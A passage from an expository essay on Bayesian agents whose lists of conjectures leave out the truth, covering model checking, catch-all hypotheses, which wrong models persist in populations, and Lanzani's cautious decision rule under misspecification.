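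They already knew that the first model was false, as Gelman and Shalizi think all models in social science are. A check is meant to find out how a model fails and whether the failure matters. With ten million tosses of a fair coin, even a conjecture that the chance of heads is 0.501 would be more than six standard deviations off, though the error would make hardly any decision worse. In the insurance example, by contrast, the agent that believes conjecture A expects 50 losses in 1,000 periods and sees about 100. A check on the number of losses would reveal the error that leads the agent to decline the cover.

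### Whether checking is part of Bayesian reasoning

Gelman and Shalizi argue that checking a model lies outside Bayesian updating. They compare a statistician using a Bayesian model to an employer who can't fully trust an employee. The employee is the Bayesian agent, which is certain that one of its conjectures is true. The statistician doesn't share that certainty, so he or she has to inspect the agent's work by other means. This doesn't require a rival model. Physicists knew around 1900 that Newtonian physics had serious problems, before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it.

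Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, agrees that the posterior identifies only the least bad values, but objects to rejecting a model by its p-value. He generated 50 data points from a curve with occasional outliers and fitted a straight line with Gaussian noise. The curvature was easy to see, but a reasonable numerical measure of it gave a p-value of 0.116, which would not normally count against the line. An analyst who wanted to reject the line could have tried other measures until one gave a low enough p-value. When Kruschke instead added a term for curvature and allowed for outliers, the posterior estimate of the curvature was 0.23, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.26.

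This is a good argument for expanding the model, which Gelman and Shalizi also recommend, but somebody has to think of the expansion. Kruschke suggests that noticing a pattern might itself be Bayesian inference, in which the mind weighs a vast set of possible patterns. Even if so, that set is another list of conjectures and may also leave out the truth. Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013), in *The humble Bayesian*, take a middle position. They keep Bayesian inference as the central method but expect its users to check their models and judge whether the results can support conclusions about the world.

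### A conjecture that covers everything else

A more direct reply is to add "none of the above" to the list, so that its posterior probability can rise when the other conjectures do badly. Philosophers call this a catch-all hypothesis. *The “catch-all” factor* (Barnard, 2015) reproduces part of a discussion, published in 1962, in which the statistician George Barnard told Savage why statisticians might need a catch-all. Probabilities add up to one only over a complete set of possibilities, and Barnard thought that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain the data.

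Bayes' rule, however, needs a likelihood for the catch-all. Suppose the agent with four conjectures gives the catch-all a prior of 1% and divides the rest equally among the four, then sees 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. If the catch-all stands for a fair coin, the odds favor it over 0.6 by about 30 million to 1. If it gives equal weight to every chance of heads from 0 to 1, the odds are about 1.2 million to 1. If it covers only coins that land heads more than 95% of the time, the odds are practically zero. The agent therefore has to describe what it has left out before it can use the catch-all to detect that the whole list is wrong.

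The agent also can't ignore the problem by giving the catch-all a tiny prior. Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*, imagine an urn with 10¹⁵ balls and 26 theories about its contents. Theory A has a prior of about one half and says that every ball is labeled A except one, which is labeled Z. Theories B to Y say the same for their own letters. Theory Z, whose prior is only about 1.5 in 100 million, says that every ball is a Z. If someone draws a Z, theory A's probability should fall to well under one in a million. But a person who left out theory Z as too unlikely would still give theory A a probability of about one half.

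Fitelson and Thomason conclude that we can safely ignore unknown theories only if we are sure that none of them explains the evidence, or if some known theory makes the evidence reasonably probable. The second condition works well for a single surprising observation but is less useful for a long record, because even a true conjecture gives any particular sequence of 1,000 tosses a tiny probability.

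Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, try to include a catch-all hypothesis without inventing numbers for it. In their example, a food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She thinks each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen is careful and a 20% chance if it isn't. All five tests are positive, which favors the careless kitchen by 3.2 million to 1. But even if the kitchen is careless, the probability of five positives is only 0.00032, and she begins to wonder whether her test strips are contaminated, which would make every test positive.

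Standard Bayesian updating has no step for adding this third hypothesis. Wenmackers and Romeijn use sets of probabilities to leave the catch-all's numbers unspecified, an idea they trace to Abner Shimony's work in 1970. When the inspector thinks of the strips, she splits the catch-all into the new hypothesis and a smaller catch-all, and keeps the old ratio of 3.2 million to 1 between the two kitchens. The five positives then support contamination, although she saw them before she thought of it. The rule is sensible for changing a list, but it doesn't tell her when to look for a new hypothesis. She looks for one because the result is too improbable under both old ones, which is in effect a predictive check.

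### What the probability of a false conjecture means

After 100 tosses of a fair coin with 50 heads, the agent with four conjectures gives 0.6 a probability of 0.999. If the agent knows that the true value isn't on its list, 0.999 can't be its probability that 0.6 is true, and it should pay nothing for a ticket that pays 1 if the 0.6 conjecture is true. Gelman and Shalizi make the same point about statisticians, most of whom don't believe their models and so should give the whole set of conjectures a probability of zero.

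The number could instead be how probable 0.6 would be if one of the four conjectures were true. Kruschke treats all Bayesian inference this way, as conditional on the assumed models. The agent's calculations are then correct for an imaginary coin that fits one of the conjectures, but the agent has to bet on the real coin.

We could also read 0.999 as the probability that 0.6 is the closest conjecture on the list. This reading fits the long run when a single conjecture is closest, because the posterior on that conjecture goes to one. But 0.999 is too high after only 100 tosses. The closest conjecture is 0.6 whenever the true chance of heads is between about 0.447 and 0.774. Someone who initially considers every chance from 0 to 1 equally likely should give that range a probability of about 86% after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. The odds that 0.6 is closer than 0.3 are then about 6 to 1,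 while Bayes' rule on the short list gives 800 to 1. The rule's odds are too high because they are calculated as if the chance of heads were exactly 0.3 or 0.6, when the true chance may be some way from the closest conjecture. If two conjectures are equally close, the reading fails even in the long run, because the agent is usually almost certain of one of them.

The probabilities could also be working weights, which the agent chooses because they lead to good forecasts or decisions. Gelman and Shalizi treat the prior partly in this way, as a device that makes estimates less sensitive to accidents in the data. A weight of one third on 0.3 and two thirds on 0.6 is then justified, because the combined forecast is 0.5, which is exactly right for a fair coin. But on this view the agent has no obvious reason to use Bayes' rule, which moves the weights away from those values as the tosses accumulate.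 *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, a post on a statistics blog, argues similarly that when no model is true, it can be better for the weights to stay away from 0 and 1, because the closest model may still be arbitrarily far from the truth.

None of these interpretations justifies betting at the posterior odds. An agent that knows its list is incomplete can use the posterior to rank its conjectures, but it needs a check or a record of past results before it bets heavily on the top-ranked one.

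### Which wrong lists survive

Most of the theory of misspecified learning assumes that agents never question their lists. Esponda and Pouzo describe newer research on which wrong models last when agents can question them. In one approach, which Cuimin Ba has studied, an agent switches to a rival model only when the evidence for it is strong. For example, an agent that believes 0.6 could switch to 0.5 when the likelihood ratio in favor of 0.5 reaches 20. With a fair coin this typically takes about 150 tosses. If 0.6 were right, the ratio would start at 1 and its expected value after each toss would equal its current value, so the chance of its ever reaching 20 would be at most one in 20.

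Such a rule selects the model that fits better, but adopting a better-fitting model can lead an agent to choose worse actions. In *Which misspecifications persist?*, Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023) study a large population in which a few agents occasionally adopt a longer list, and ask whether that list spreads. Each generation inherits its parents' lists but not their beliefs, and learns from the data the previous generation produced. Lists that lead to higher payoffs become more common.

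One of their examples is about income tax. People choose an effort of 3, 4 or 5, at a cost of 0, 0.5 or 1.38, and their income is their effort plus Gaussian noise. The tax is one sixth of income up to 5.33 and eleven twelfths of anything above that.

| Effort | Average payoff | Who chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.50 | People who allow for a tax rate that rises smoothly with income |
| 4 | 2.80 | People who know the true tax |
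| 5 | 2.60 | People who think everyone pays a fixed percentage |

At first everyone thinks that the tax is a fixed percentage, so they work too much. A few people then consider that the rate might rise with income. Their model fits the data better, but all the data come from people who choose an effort of 5 and earn close to 5.33, where the rate jumps. People with this model assume that the rate rises as steeply everywhere, cut their effort to 3, and do worse than people with the cruder model, so the better model dies out.

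Whether a longer list helps can also depend on what other people do. In Fudenberg and Lanzani's version of the seller with prices of 2 and 10, all sellers believe in a demand curve that predicts sales of 33.3 at the low price and 6.7 at the high one. The true averages are 34 and 2. Suppose a few sellers start to consider a slightly wider range of curves. If 35 sellers in 36 charge the low price, most of the data come from that price, where demand is higher than predicted. These few sellers then raise their estimate of demand at both prices, charge 10, and earn 20 on average instead of 68. When fewer than about 97% of sellers charge the low price, the data mostly reflect the poor sales at 10, so the few charge 2, do better than average, and their list spreads. The wrong list therefore survives in this example only where it loses sellers little revenue. Average revenue in the surviving equilibria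 is at least 66.5, out of a possible 68.

Newcomers can undermine an old list even if they do no better, because others learn from the data their unusual actions produce. Fudenberg and Lanzani suggest that false beliefs last longer in closed groups whose members want the same things, since they act alike and see the same narrow range of results. If a false list fits everything its users observe, adding conjectures cannot improve the fit, so the list survives every such extension. This is true for the overconfident worker who can believe in any return. A uniformly strict equilibrium also survives small extensions, because its action remains the best one after a slight change in beliefs.

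Kevin He and Jonathan Libgober have shown that in games, a player with a correct model can do worse than one with a false model. For example, suppose the price is 1 minus the total output of two firms, and production costs nothing. If both firms know this, each produces 1/3 and earns 1/9. If one firm insists that the price is 1.25 minus total output, it produces 1/2, its rival cuts back to 1/4, and the mistaken firm earns 1/8. That firm expects a price of 0.5 and gets 0.25, so comparing the two would reveal its mistake, but correcting it would reduce the firm's profit.

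Some agents never look at the data that would prove them wrong. Tristan Gagnon-Bartsch, Matthew Rabin and Joshua Schwartzstein study people who pay attention only to what is relevant to their choices under their model. Suppose an agent bets on a coin that usually lands tails, and its list contains only 0.6 and 0.9 as the probability of heads. It should bet on heads under either conjecture, so it has no reason to count the tosses and may never notice that tails is more common. If the list also included 0.4, the agent would have a reason to count, and the count would show whether any of the three values fits. According to Fudenberg and Lanzani, this theory allows people to adopt a correct model if their old one is wrong about the probability of something they do watch.

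People who do notice a problem may not fix it properly. Fudenberg and Lanzani cite a finding by Ignacio Esponda, Emanuel Vespa and Sevgi Yuksel that people facing evidence they can't explain usually make small adjustments that still leave out the correct model.

### Acting on a list one doesn't trust

An agent that suspects its list but can't think of a better one can still act more cautiously. In Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule but chooses actions differently. To evaluate an action under a conjecture C, it imagines an opponent who can replace C with any other distribution p but pays a price for moving away from C. The value of the action under C is

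the smallest possible value, over all p, of (average payoff under p + (1/λ) × KL divergence of C from p)

The agent averages these values over its conjectures, weighted by its posterior, and takes the action with the highest average. λ measures its concern about misspecification. When λ is close to zero, the opponent's penalty for changing the conjecture is so large that the agent maximizes its expected payoff. When λ is very large, the agent prepares for the worst outcome that its conjectures allow. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced this kind of caution into macroeconomics in 2001, mostly with a single model and a fixed λ.

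Lanzani's main addition is to let the concern depend on how well the list has explained the data. After t observations,

λ = (log likelihood of the best alternative − log likelihood of the best listed conjecture) ÷ (c × t)

Here the alternatives include many distributions that aren't on the list, and the constant c sets how tolerant the agent is. For a coin, the alternatives can be all chances of heads from 0 to 1. The concern then equals the KL divergence of the best listed conjecture from the observed frequencies, divided by c. The agent therefore reacts to how badly its best conjecture fits in absolute terms, which its posterior doesn't measure.

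In Lanzani's coin example, an agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. A correct bet pays 1, a wrong one loses 1, and staying out pays nothing. The true chance of heads is 0.6, but the agent considers only 0.4 and 0.9. An ordinary Bayesian agent comes to believe 0.4 and bets on tails. It expects to gain 0.2 per toss but loses 0.2 on average.

The cautious agent also comes to believe 0.4, but that conjecture has a divergence of 0.081 from the true law. With c = 0.1, its concern settles at 0.81. It then values the bet on tails at about −0.19 and declines it, as it would with any c below 0.2. If 0.6 were on the list, the misfit would go to zero, and the agent would bet on heads and gain 0.2 per toss.

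This caution can also lower the agent's payoff. If the list contains only 0.9, an ordinary agent bets on heads and happens to be right. The cautious agent with c = 0.1 stays out because 0.9 fits so badly, and so gives up 0.2 per toss. It knows that its conjecture is wrong, but its rule doesn't use the fact that heads has come up 60% of the time.

Lanzani proves that a suitable c gives the agent two guarantees. In the long run, it earns at least about as much as it could secure whatever happened, and if one of its conjectures is close enough to the truth, it earns nearly the best possible average. The proof assumes that the same conjecture is closest whatever the agent does and that learning about one action's results also settles the agent's predictions for the others. In some problems, a concern that grows faster or slower than the average misfit can't give both guarantees. The right c depends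 on the decision problem, so an agent may not know which to use.

How the agent responds to misfit also determines where its behavior can settle when every conjecture on its list is false. If its concern fades relative to the average misfit, the agent can settle only at a Berk–Nash equilibrium, like an agent with no doubts. If it overreacts, for example by dividing the total misfit by √t instead of t, its concern grows without limit, and it ends up choosing as if the worst case were certain. Under Lanzani's rule, the agent settles only where its action is the best cautious choice given the closest conjectures and the misfit this action produces. If some conjecture correctly describes the results of the final action, the concern disappears and the agent is in a self-confirming equilibrium.

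Caution reduces some mistakes and makes others worse. People who think that a progressive tax is a fixed percentage work too much, but those who notice how poorly this explains their tax bills work less. Lanzani connects this to a study by Alex Rees-Jones and Dmitry Taubinsky, in which about 40% of people had beliefs that fit the fixed-percentage mistake but fewer acted on it. The buyer who ignores selection already offers too little, and doubt about the model can lower the offer further, because a lower offer is safer.

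An agent whose concern depends on the data may also never settle on one action. In Lanzani's example, a central bank chooses between a conservative policy and an aggressive one that accepts more inflation to reduce unemployment. Its model omits that the aggressive policy makes inflation more variable. Under the conservative policy, the model fits well, so the bank's concern fades and it tries the aggressive policy. The model then fits badly, and the bank's concern grows until it returns to the conservative policy. When c is small enough, neither policy can last. Unlike the seller with two conjectures, which kept switching because its beliefs changed, the bank switches even when its beliefs about the economy stay the same. If the share of time it spends on each policy converges, the limit must satisfy an equilibrium condition like the seller's, with the bank's concern matching its model's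 average misfit. As it approaches that limit, the bank becomes almost indifferent between the policies, so it has little reason to stop switching.
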